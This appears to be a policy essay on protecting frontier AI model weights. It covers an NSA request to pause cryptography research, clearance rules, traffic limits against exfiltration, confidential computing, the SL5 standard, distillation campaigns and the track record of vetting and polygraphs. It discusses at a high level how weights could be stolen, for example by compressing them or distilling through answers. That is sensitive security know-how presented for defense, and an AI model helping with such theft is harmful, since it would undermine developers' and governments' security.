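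The government won its injunction against Morland but failed to protect the secret, because an outsider could reconstruct it. Outsiders can also reconstruct algorithmic insights, but nobody can work out the trillion particular numbers in a model's weights by reading documents and talking to engineers. A rival can still train a different model that is just as good. An order to keep the weights themselves secret would therefore be easier to make effective than the injunction against Morland was.

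A similar injunction against an AI developer might be harder to obtain. Judge Warren could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows such injunctions, and no comparable law covers AI models. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could raise a free speech defense much like The Progressive's. A developer that already keeps its weights secret would have less use for that defense and would more likely object to losing customers, staff or control of its business.

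### The NSA's request

In late 2026 the government faced a similar problem with research by AI companies, and it appears to have simply asked them to stop.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed the NSA, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

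In a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that all three companies had paused. One of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. The statement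 did not mention a pause or a legal order.

None of these accounts mentions a legal power behind the request. The findings would easily meet two of the conditions in Executive Order 13526, since cryptology is on its list and the damage from disclosure could be described. But the companies apparently produced the findings with their own staff and models. The NSA could classify its own analysis of what they reported without gaining authority over the companies' notes. If the agency also chose who worked on the problem and who saw the results, it would have a better claim to "control" of the findings.

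The companies may still have found the request about cryptography hard to refuse, since they could soon need the government's goodwill for their next models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that a June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The framework for these reviews was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

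At least one chief executive, OpenAI's Sam Altman, also agreed with the policy, saying on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. Such cooperation has a precedent in the early 1980s, when the NSA, after the trouble over Davida's patent, persuaded many academic cryptographers to submit papers for voluntary review before publication.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser welcomes coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of flaws in systems people use. But she argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. The two companies cited her argument in their statement,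 though they reportedly complied with the pause. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) also warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed.

Goldwasser's objection is stronger against pausing the search for weaknesses than against keeping existing findings secret. Keeping a known weakness secret gives banks and agencies time to replace the affected systems, even if a foreign laboratory eventually finds it too. But while the search is paused, a rival has time to find the next weakness first. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

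### What a company would take on

The NSA is considering stricter rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would let the agency see significant findings first, according to Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for people who work on its contracts, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

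Under the existing system, a company that wants to handle classified information needs a facility clearance, a finding that the firm itself is trustworthy. As with a SCIF, the company needs a sponsor, either an agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. The company then signs a security agreement, and its senior executives get their own clearances. It must appoint people to run security and watch for insider threats, and it must report suspicious contacts and let government inspectors in.

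The government would also have to approve the developer's buildings and computers, including any it rents from a cloud company. If a frontier model is spread across several data centers, the developer might have to rebuild much of its operation before the first classified training run.

The government also examines who owns the firm. Companies must disclose significant foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and if a foreign investor has real influence, the company may not get a clearance until it limits that influence. For a small foreign stake, a board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens approved by the government. AI developers have raised money around the world. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic.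 Minority stakes like these would probably lead to restrictions on the investors rather than refusal of a clearance.

Staffing would be a more immediate problem, because clearances go almost entirely to citizens. Geo News reports that the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

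If a company thought an agency had wrongly classified its work, its cleared staff could challenge the decision, first within the agency and then before an appeals panel. According to ISOO, that panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

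## Can classified weights serve a mass market?

A company whose model became classified would have to protect the weights the way defense contractors protect secrets, by keeping few copies, on separate networks in approved buildings, and giving access only to cleared staff. But the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users runs many copies at once, in data centers in several countries, and has to connect them to the internet so that customers can reach them.

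Serving 500 million people a day would take roughly 1,700 copies of a model running at once, and more at busy hours. This assumes that each person gets back 3,000 tokens a day, a little over 2,000 words, and that one copy can generate 10,000 tokens a second across all its users. The service would then generate 1.5 trillion tokens a day, or about 17 million a second. The real number of copies depends on the model and the hardware, and could be several times higher or lower.

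Some of those copies will be abroad. Developers want machines near their customers, some countries require personal data to stay within their borders, and electricity is often cheaper in other countries. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in a large data center project in Abu Dhabi. The US government also keeps secrets abroad, but in embassies and on bases that it controls.

GPS is a precedent for serving the public from a partly secret system. Billions of people use this military network, which also sends encrypted signals for the armed forces. But a GPS satellite broadcasts the same thing to everyone, whereas a chatbot answers whatever strangers ask, and each answer reveals a little of what the model can do. An agency that classified the weights would also have to decide which answers were unclassified.

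### From the training cluster to the customer

The weights pass through many hands before a customer types a question. The details differ between companies, but the path usually looks like this.

| Step | Where the weights are | Who might reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of thousands of chips, with regular backup copies on disk | Training engineers, administrators of the cluster, data center technicians |
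| Storage | In encrypted files | Anyone who can get both the files and the keys |
| Testing and adjustment | In extra copies on research machines | Researchers who retrain, examine or shrink the model |
| Distribution | On the way to each serving site | Release engineers and the staff who run the transfer systems |
| Serving | In the memory of the chips that answer customers | Engineers who maintain the serving software, plus the cloud company's administrators and technicians |

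Customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the way to a serving site, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. A mass market therefore adds most of the exposure during serving, because more machines hold readable weights and many of those machines belong to someone else.

Developers can limit how many people have access to weights. In a May 2025 security report, Anthropic described a system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Cloud partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protections against their own insiders. Companies can apply need-to-know in this way without classifying the weights. Practice elsewhere was looser at the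 time. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

### How far traffic limits go

Anthropic's report also described limits on how fast data can leave the systems where its weights are kept. Copying out a two-terabyte model (two trillion weights of one byte each) would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second. Such a limit slows theft however the attacker got in. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

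At roughly four bytes per token, though, the imaginary service above sends its users six terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the weights. Any single limit on the whole service's output that was high enough for legitimate answers would also be high enough to let the weights out.

Separate limits at each site work much better. If the developer spreads the service over 100 sites, each needs to send only 60 gigabytes a day. A thief who took over one site's entire allowance would need 33 days to remove the weights, and customers there would get no answers during that time. A thief who used only one percent of the allowance to avoid notice would need nine years. So traffic limits are compatible with a mass market, at least for text.

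Several things shrink the margin. The allowances of 100 sites add up, so the developer has to monitor their total. Images and video use far more data than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes how a thief can compress the weights before moving them, so the limit has to be set for a file smaller than the original. The developer also has to deliver each new model to every site, so the central store needs either a fast outgoing channel or a courier.

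Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress answers before they leave and set a lower limit on outgoing data. For the most capable models, the paper suggests allowing only replies a few bits long to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full answer for the customer. That would make theft over the network extremely slow, but the customer would be talking mostly to the weaker model.

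Another safeguard, listed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), is to let a message leave the serving machine only if it matches an incoming request. An attacker would then have to pose as a customer to get anything out, and the developer can check who its customers are.

### Locking the weights inside the chip

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights on the serving machine, where they have to be readable. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks what software is running on it and signs a report with that key. The developer's server compares the report with a list of approved chips and software. If everything matches, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this chip can open. The chip then decrypts the weights in protected memory. The cloud company's administrators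 control the rest of the machine but see only encrypted data.

If this technology worked perfectly, it would do more than any other to reconcile secret weights with a mass market, because a developer could safely put its weights in a building it didn't control. Today's chips fall short. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which depend on the machine's ordinary processor to keep other software out of their memory. Manufacturers also don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks, which is a serious omission because a foreign spy service might recruit a technician with access to the machines. Finally, an attacker might cause a leak by combining operations that are harmless individually.

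A tamper-resistant weight module would go further. This purpose-built hardware would hold the weights, run the model and resist anyone who tries to open it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work that would improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and the module eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that accounts for how hard the work is and how much of it others are already doing. Only 14 people took part in the workshop where importance was scored, so the exact ranks mean little, but both projects are plausibly valuable and slow.

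Some companies are trying to avoid storing weights in a file. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the start-up Taalas makes chips with a model's weights built permanently into the circuits, and these chips run about ten times as fast as ordinary AI chips. Nobody could copy such a model over a network. However, the chip's design would have to include the weights, so the people who design and manufacture it would become new targets for spies. The developer would also need new chips for every new model, which is awkward when models are replaced every few months.

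### What the SL5 Standard leaves out

The SL5 Standard, whose first draft dates from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what a data center would need to meet the top level of RAND's scale. A nonprofit task force wrote it with help from former government officials and security staff at frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

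The draft describes two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network for research, training and internal use of the models. It can link several buildings, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. Inside it are "weight enclaves," the only places where machines can access the protected weights. Each enclave has to fit in one facility and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers can't type experimental code into it. Hardware at the boundary caps the outgoing data, so the cap holds even if an attacker controls all the software. Data that exceeds the cap travels on encrypted drives.

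The buildings follow the American rules for SCIFs, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. But under the standard, the company, rather than the government, decides which models need protection, and the company's security chief approves the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such self-approval means much, and note that government contractors can get better encryption devices than other companies.

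All this is a private imitation of classified handling, and it resolves the conflict with the mass market by not serving that market. The public cannot reach anything on the protected network, so the network cannot meet RAND's condition that a commercial model stay online for its customers. The draft is meant mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, on the theory that its best models will then be worth more inside the company than as products. Thiergart's list of unsolved problems in a 2025 talk had included whether a developer could keep running a model for users at all at SL5.

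The traffic cap would hamper even internal work. The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs researchers need, and the draft says developers must find other controls if they are not. To save traffic, it suggests removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the chips would have to exchange far more data than the cap allows.

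### Commercial models on secret networks

Some commercial models already run in classified facilities. In 2025 OpenAI installed its o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By August Venado was on a classified network and ran o3 for researchers at all three American nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

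At the same time, OpenAI was selling o3 to the public. The briefcases protected one copy of the weights while others sat in commercial data centers, and a spy would have gone after the easiest one to steal. The secret network did protect the laboratories' questions, the weapons data they fed in and the answers they got, and the arrangement makes sense for that purpose.

The deployment shows that a developer can deliver a frontier model by hand and that a government laboratory can run it without the internet, both of which the SL5 Standard would require. But Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer, and its 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips could hold only about 120 copies of a two-terabyte model if each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. That is about seven percent of what the hypothetical mass-market service needs.

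The military went much further in May 2026, when the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The agreements involve two types of network, one for information up to the secret level and one for more sensitive material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

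Cloud companies are building places to run these models. Amazon has opened a cloud for private companies' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans to run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers with the defense contractor Leidos (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). These projects suggest that a large AI computer can fit in an accredited building. They don't contradict Nevo's claim that no existing facility could also withstand a top-priority attack by a leading state, because accreditation requires much less security.

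Palantir offers government agencies air-gapped systems that run Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026). Nvidia publishes the weights of those models for anyone to download, so the air gap is meant to protect the agencies' data and the new weights that result when they retrain a model on that data, rather than the original weights.

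Retrained versions are the best candidates for secrecy, since they never have to leave the secret network. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had begun using frontier models tuned for the military by September 2026. A thief who stole the public version would miss whatever the tuning added but still get most of the model's general ability.

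### Copying through the answers

A developer that kept every copy of its weights safe would still be exposed to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A competitor collects the stronger model's answers, with the reasoning steps behind them if possible, discards the poor ones, and trains its own model on the rest. The competitor can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts.

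In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The advisory says these firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They got around American companies' bans on Chinese users through resellers known as "transfer stations," and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

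The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' strategy and say it greatly reduced the time and money they needed. But the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list may also cover later versions of DeepSeek's models. If this is an error, it casts more doubt on the claims about which models DeepSeek distilled than on the agencies' general finding.

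Traffic limits can't stop distillation, because the data leaves as ordinary answers and takes up little space. Ten billion tokens are about 40 gigabytes, or 2 percent of the size of the two-terabyte model, and the hypothetical mass-market service generates that much in about ten minutes. Classifying the weights wouldn't prevent distillation either, unless the government also restricted who could use the model.

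The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects, and they might never find out why their answers got worse.

Keeping weights secret is still worthwhile. Someone who steals them gets the whole model at once, including abilities that the public service blocks. A distiller gets an imperfect copy of the behavior it can observe and still has to pay for training. If a developer blocks requests for help with breaking into computers, for example, a rival will find it harder to distill that skill. Those blocked abilities are also the ones a government would have most reason to protect. But a company can't keep rivals from studying ordinary skills, such as writing and programming, while selling them to everyone.

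### Guarding only the unreleased models

A government could instead apply the strictest protection only to models that the public can't yet use, which would mostly remove the conflict with the mass market. An unreleased model needs fewer copies, can stay in one or a few buildings and gets no queries from the public. The SL5 Standard proposes something close to this, with the company's less dangerous models running outside the enclaves.

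The weakness of this approach is that companies build models to sell them. If a model spends four months in an enclave and then goes out to 100 serving sites, a spy can wait until then. The protection would still keep the model from a rival for those four months, which matters if the developer is using it to build the next one. To keep the weights safe for longer, the government would have to delay the release, and someone would have to bear the lost revenue.

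A developer can reduce that trade-off by distilling its own model. Companies already train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones because the small ones are cheaper to run. The large model could stay in the enclave while the public used the small one. Rivals could then steal or distill only the small model, though they would still get some of what it had learned from the large one.

A powerful model could also be released to a short list of approved users, but the list would depend on the judgment of the people who draw it up. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Most people would put the NSA near the top of such a list because it helps defend the government's most sensitive networks.

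Even if a model is kept unreleased, the developer's own researchers need to use it every day. Some need direct access to its weights to retrain it or study how it works, and many of the researchers are foreign citizens, who can rarely get a clearance.

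## Do security clearances keep spies out, and whom do they exclude?

A rule that only cleared people may work on frontier models would exclude many of the foreign researchers who build them. A government might accept that loss if vetting reliably kept spies out, but it doesn't. Most of the Americans known to have spied for a foreign government held a clearance when they started. Vetting may have stopped or deterred others, but few of them appear in public records.

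### From questionnaire to clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. An agency, or a contractor with a facility clearance, must first offer the person a job and sponsor them, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide that RAND wrote for the US government. The applicant then fills out a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Lying on it is a crime. The agency checks the answers against credit, identity and police databases, and may then grant an interim clearance.

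Next, an investigator collects records and, for higher clearances, interviews the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance under 13 government-wide guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, finances and personal conduct. A debt or a foreign spouse does not automatically disqualify anyone. Some agencies, mainly in intelligence, also require a polygraph test, in which a machine records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions.

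Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people every five or ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, an automated system that regularly searches databases for signs of trouble, such as arrests, suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. In May, DCSA, the Pentagon agency that conducts more than 95 percent of background investigations, ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' staff, who must instead update their questionnaire every five years (DCSA, 2026). Continuous vetting can detect a bankruptcy within days or weeks, but not a conversation with a foreign intelligence officer that leaves no record.

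New applicants at private companies wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, according to figures that DCSA gave an industry committee in 2026 and the trade site ClearanceJobs reported. More than half of the Top Secret wait falls between the end of the investigation and the decision. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model could come and go before a new engineer is cleared to work on it.

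The trend in clearance waits is unclear. GAO, the watchdog agency of Congress, found that waits for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, but they have since fallen. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 148 days for high-risk national security positions in early 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025 but still nearly twice the target of 75. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The data may also be unreliable. A job-board article, *What DCSA Actually Does*, cites a December 2025 GAO review that found 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate.

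About 80 percent of people in vetting start work sooner, after a preliminary decision based on partial checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An AI company could do the same, but a new employee might then reach sensitive systems months before anyone had finished checking their past. Continuous vetting also creates work for investigators. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting human investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000.

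### Who spied, and why

The Defense Department founded the research center PERSEREC in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. PERSEREC's most detailed public study of spies, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 Americans using open sources.

Herbig counts 186 of the 209 as classic spies, meaning that they passed or tried to pass controlled national security information to a foreign government. Of these, 134 held a clearance when they began spying, another 10 used what they had learned under an earlier clearance, and 20 worked with an accomplice who had access. The figure of 134 slightly overstates how many turned after being cleared, because a few people agreed to spy before seeking a sensitive job. But Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, agrees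 that employees more often turn to spying after they are hired, when circumstances make it look attractive, and that organizations only occasionally hire someone who is hiding a plan to spy.

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who trained new recruits, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and blamed a bitter and costly divorce. The CIA had hired him more than a decade earlier, before the divorce, so screening at that time could not have revealed it.

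Herbig sorted the spies by when they began and judged the strongest motive of each:

| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Anger at an employer | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing a lover, relative, friend or handler | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Money and divided loyalty are now about equally common motives for spying, though Herbig warns that judgments about motive are subjective, particularly since spies who have been caught tend to describe their own motives favorably. Credit checks help screen for the money motive, but debt is a much better warning sign than ambition or greed, which don't show up in a credit report.

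Of the people who began spying after 1989, 59 percent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and friends and relatives brought in the rest. An investigator who looks for suspicious foreign contacts may find none, because many spies had no such contact until they walked into an embassy or sent an email.

Foreign ties still matter. Naturalized citizens made up 34 percent of the post-1989 group, up from 16 percent in the 1980s, although they are well under a tenth of the American population. Part of the gap may come from where investigators look. It may also arise because the study counts export violations and work as an unregistered foreign agent, crimes that often involve people with business or family abroad. But two-thirds of the group were American by birth, and more than half had no known foreign relatives, so a system that concentrated on immigrants would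 miss most of the spies. Herbig's database contains only Americans, so it can't show whether foreign citizens are more likely to spy.

The low rate of known spying among people with clearances doesn't show how well vetting works. Herbig counts 37 offenders since 1990 who held clearances when they began, in a period when millions of people had them. Judging by ClearanceJobs' figures, continuous vetting alone now covers roughly 3.9 million people. The low rate could mean that vetting screens out most would-be spies, that very few people would spy anyway, or that many were never caught. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a similar group who handled the same secrets without vetting, and no such group exists.

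### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Three of the most damaging American spies of the late twentieth century all worked inside the agencies responsible for catching spies or collecting intelligence.

| Spy | Employer | Years of spying | Polygraphs while spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | 1985–1994 | Passed two |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 1979–2001, with breaks | Took none |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | 1985–2001 | Passed one |

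Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he sold the Soviet Union the names of Soviet officers who were spying for the United States. The Soviets executed at least ten of them. He earned less than $70,000 a year, yet he paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. Ames later said the KGB had advised him to sleep well, relax and cooperate with the examiner.

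Hanssen, a counterintelligence agent, knew how the FBI hunted for spies like him. His brother-in-law, another FBI agent, reported in 1990 that Hanssen had unexplained cash at home, but the bureau did not follow it up. Instead, it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, and continued after he passed a polygraph. The FBI identified Hanssen by paying a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the KGB's file on its unnamed source, with no help from background checks.

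Montes was working for Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her. A fellow student recruited her in 1984, and the next year the two women secretly traveled to Cuba, where, Herbig writes, their training included practice polygraphs. She became the agency's top analyst on Cuba and passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, but the investigator who interviewed her found too little evidence to continue. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after clues about an unidentified Cuban agent led investigators to her.

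Today's continuous vetting might well have caught Ames, whose bank deposits far exceeded his salary. It would have been much less likely to catch Montes, who spied out of conviction, took almost no money and memorized documents rather than carrying them out of the building. A database search would have missed Hanssen's payments in cash and diamonds, but a serious inquiry after his brother-in-law's report might have found them.

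Vetting has also worked. Chinese intelligence officers paid a young American, Glenn Shriver, $70,000 to seek a job in the State Department or the CIA. He failed the diplomatic service exam twice, then applied to the CIA and concealed his Chinese contacts. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any classified documents. Herbig thinks the CIA probably saw through him well before his final interviews. Shriver was an amateur, though, unlike Montes, who had been trained.

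### The arithmetic of the polygraph

A test that is usually right can still be a poor way to find spies, because spies are rare. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, worked through an example in their 2003 review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*.

Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and sets the pass mark so that the test catches 8 of the 10. At the level of accuracy the panel assumed, about 16 percent of the 9,990 honest employees, or roughly 1,600 people, would also fail. Only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. The agency would have to suspend about a sixth of its staff or investigate them all at length, and two spies would still have passed.

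The agency could make the test harder to fail, but the test would then catch only 2 of the 10 spies and pass the other 8, with about 40 false alarms. For these figures, the panel assumed a more accurate test than it thought agencies were likely to have. It concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees.

Supporters of the polygraph answer that, besides producing a pass or a fail, the test prompts some applicants to confess to things they had left off the questionnaire and deters others from applying. Nicholson, the CIA officer who spied for Russia, failed a routine test in October 1995, which set off the investigation that led to his arrest 13 months later. A failed test can be a useful lead if investigators have time to follow it and nobody treats a pass as proof of innocence.

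The test produces fewer false alarms when fewer people have access. If 500 people at an AI company could copy the weights and one of them was a spy, the same test would produce about 80 false alarms. With 50 people it would produce about eight, few enough to investigate properly. But cutting the list from 500 to 50 would improve security more than the test would, because it would also remove access from nine out of ten potential spies. A company would also need the government's involvement to use the test, because the law limits private polygraph testing.

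### Vetting files as a target

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, then the government's main keeper of clearance files, disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials attributed the theft to China, which denied responsibility.

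The files showed who had debts, who had sought treatment for drinking and who had family abroad, which is what a recruiter of spies would most like to know. Unlike passwords, the fingerprints and family ties they recorded can't be changed after a breach. The files could also help expose intelligence officers. If an American in Beijing claimed to be a diplomat but did not appear in the State Department's records, Chinese analysts could guess that the person worked for an intelligence agency. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

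DCSA has since taken over most of this work and is merging vetting records into a single repository, according to the Performance Accountability Council. That should save applicants from giving the same information twice, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service a single place to attack. If the government vetted AI researchers, its files would also list the people with access to frontier models and those people's weaknesses, which would be worth stealing even if the weights were secure.

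### Citizens only, with narrow exceptions

A 1995 executive order limits clearances to US citizens. Naturalized citizens qualify, and so can people with a second nationality, though the adjudicator will look closely at their foreign ties. An agency can give a foreign citizen limited access if it has a compelling need for that person's special expertise. This access stops at the Secret level and covers only information the United States would be willing to release to the person's home country, so the exception might help a British researcher but would do almost nothing for a Chinese or Iranian one.

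No public source gives the citizenship of everyone at the frontier developers. The best-known substitute is a study by MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute ran until 2024, of researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Most of the rest had studied in other countries. Some of those educated abroad have since become American citizens, so these figures overstate how many people a clearance rule would exclude.

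The share can be higher at individual companies. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named as recruits were immigrants, and seven had been born in China, according to The New York Times. A clearance rule might keep some of them out of Meta's closed building.

Waiting for foreign researchers to become citizens would take too long. An immigrant normally needs five years as a permanent resident before applying, and people born in China or India often wait years for permanent residence itself. So far, most have stayed in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

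### What happened when scientists left

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The government gave him a clearance during the Second World War, although he was a Chinese citizen, and sent him to Germany in 1945 to question captured rocket engineers. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a Communist and revoked his clearance. He denied the accusation, and nobody has produced convincing evidence that he spied.

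Qian could no longer do most of his work, so he decided to go back to China. The US government kept him from leaving for five years, until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official at the time, later called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Qian went on to lead China's missile program, which launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

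China had Soviet help in the 1950s and other capable engineers, so it would probably have built missiles without Qian, but more slowly. Losing his clearance limited his access to new secrets but didn't remove the ones he already knew. An AI researcher who knows how a frontier model was trained would be in a similar position. If a new rule pushed that person out, they would take the developer's algorithmic insights with them, perhaps to a Chinese competitor, but not the weights.

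More recent evidence comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding rather than stolen secrets, and several collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 university scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers there, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Nearly half of those who had held federal grants said they would now avoid applying for them.

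The researchers also tracked actual departures, using the addresses that scientists gave on their publications. More than 1,400 scientists switched from an American to a Chinese institution in 2021, about a fifth more than the year before. According to a summary by Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, yearly departures rose 75 percent after the initiative began.

The China Initiative can't account for all of the departures. The pandemic, hostility toward Asian Americans and better-funded Chinese universities also encouraged scientists to leave. The scientists were also academics, who earn far less than the staff of frontier AI companies and so had less to lose by moving. Still, a clearance rule would put more pressure on foreign researchers than the initiative did, because a foreign citizen without a clearance would lose access to the work, while most scientists of Chinese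 descent could keep their jobs under the initiative.

### Fake applicants and real families

Companies that don't vet their staff carefully risk hiring foreign operatives. Gekker and colleagues describe how North Korean operatives have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some worked from abroad by remotely controlling company computers kept in rooms in the United States known as "laptop farms."

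Vetting is well suited to stopping this because the applicant is lying about something an investigator can check. Fingerprints, a meeting in person and a call to a former employer would expose many such schemes, and a company can do most of that itself. The government can also check police, passport and intelligence records and threaten prosecution for false answers. None of these measures requires the applicant to be a citizen.

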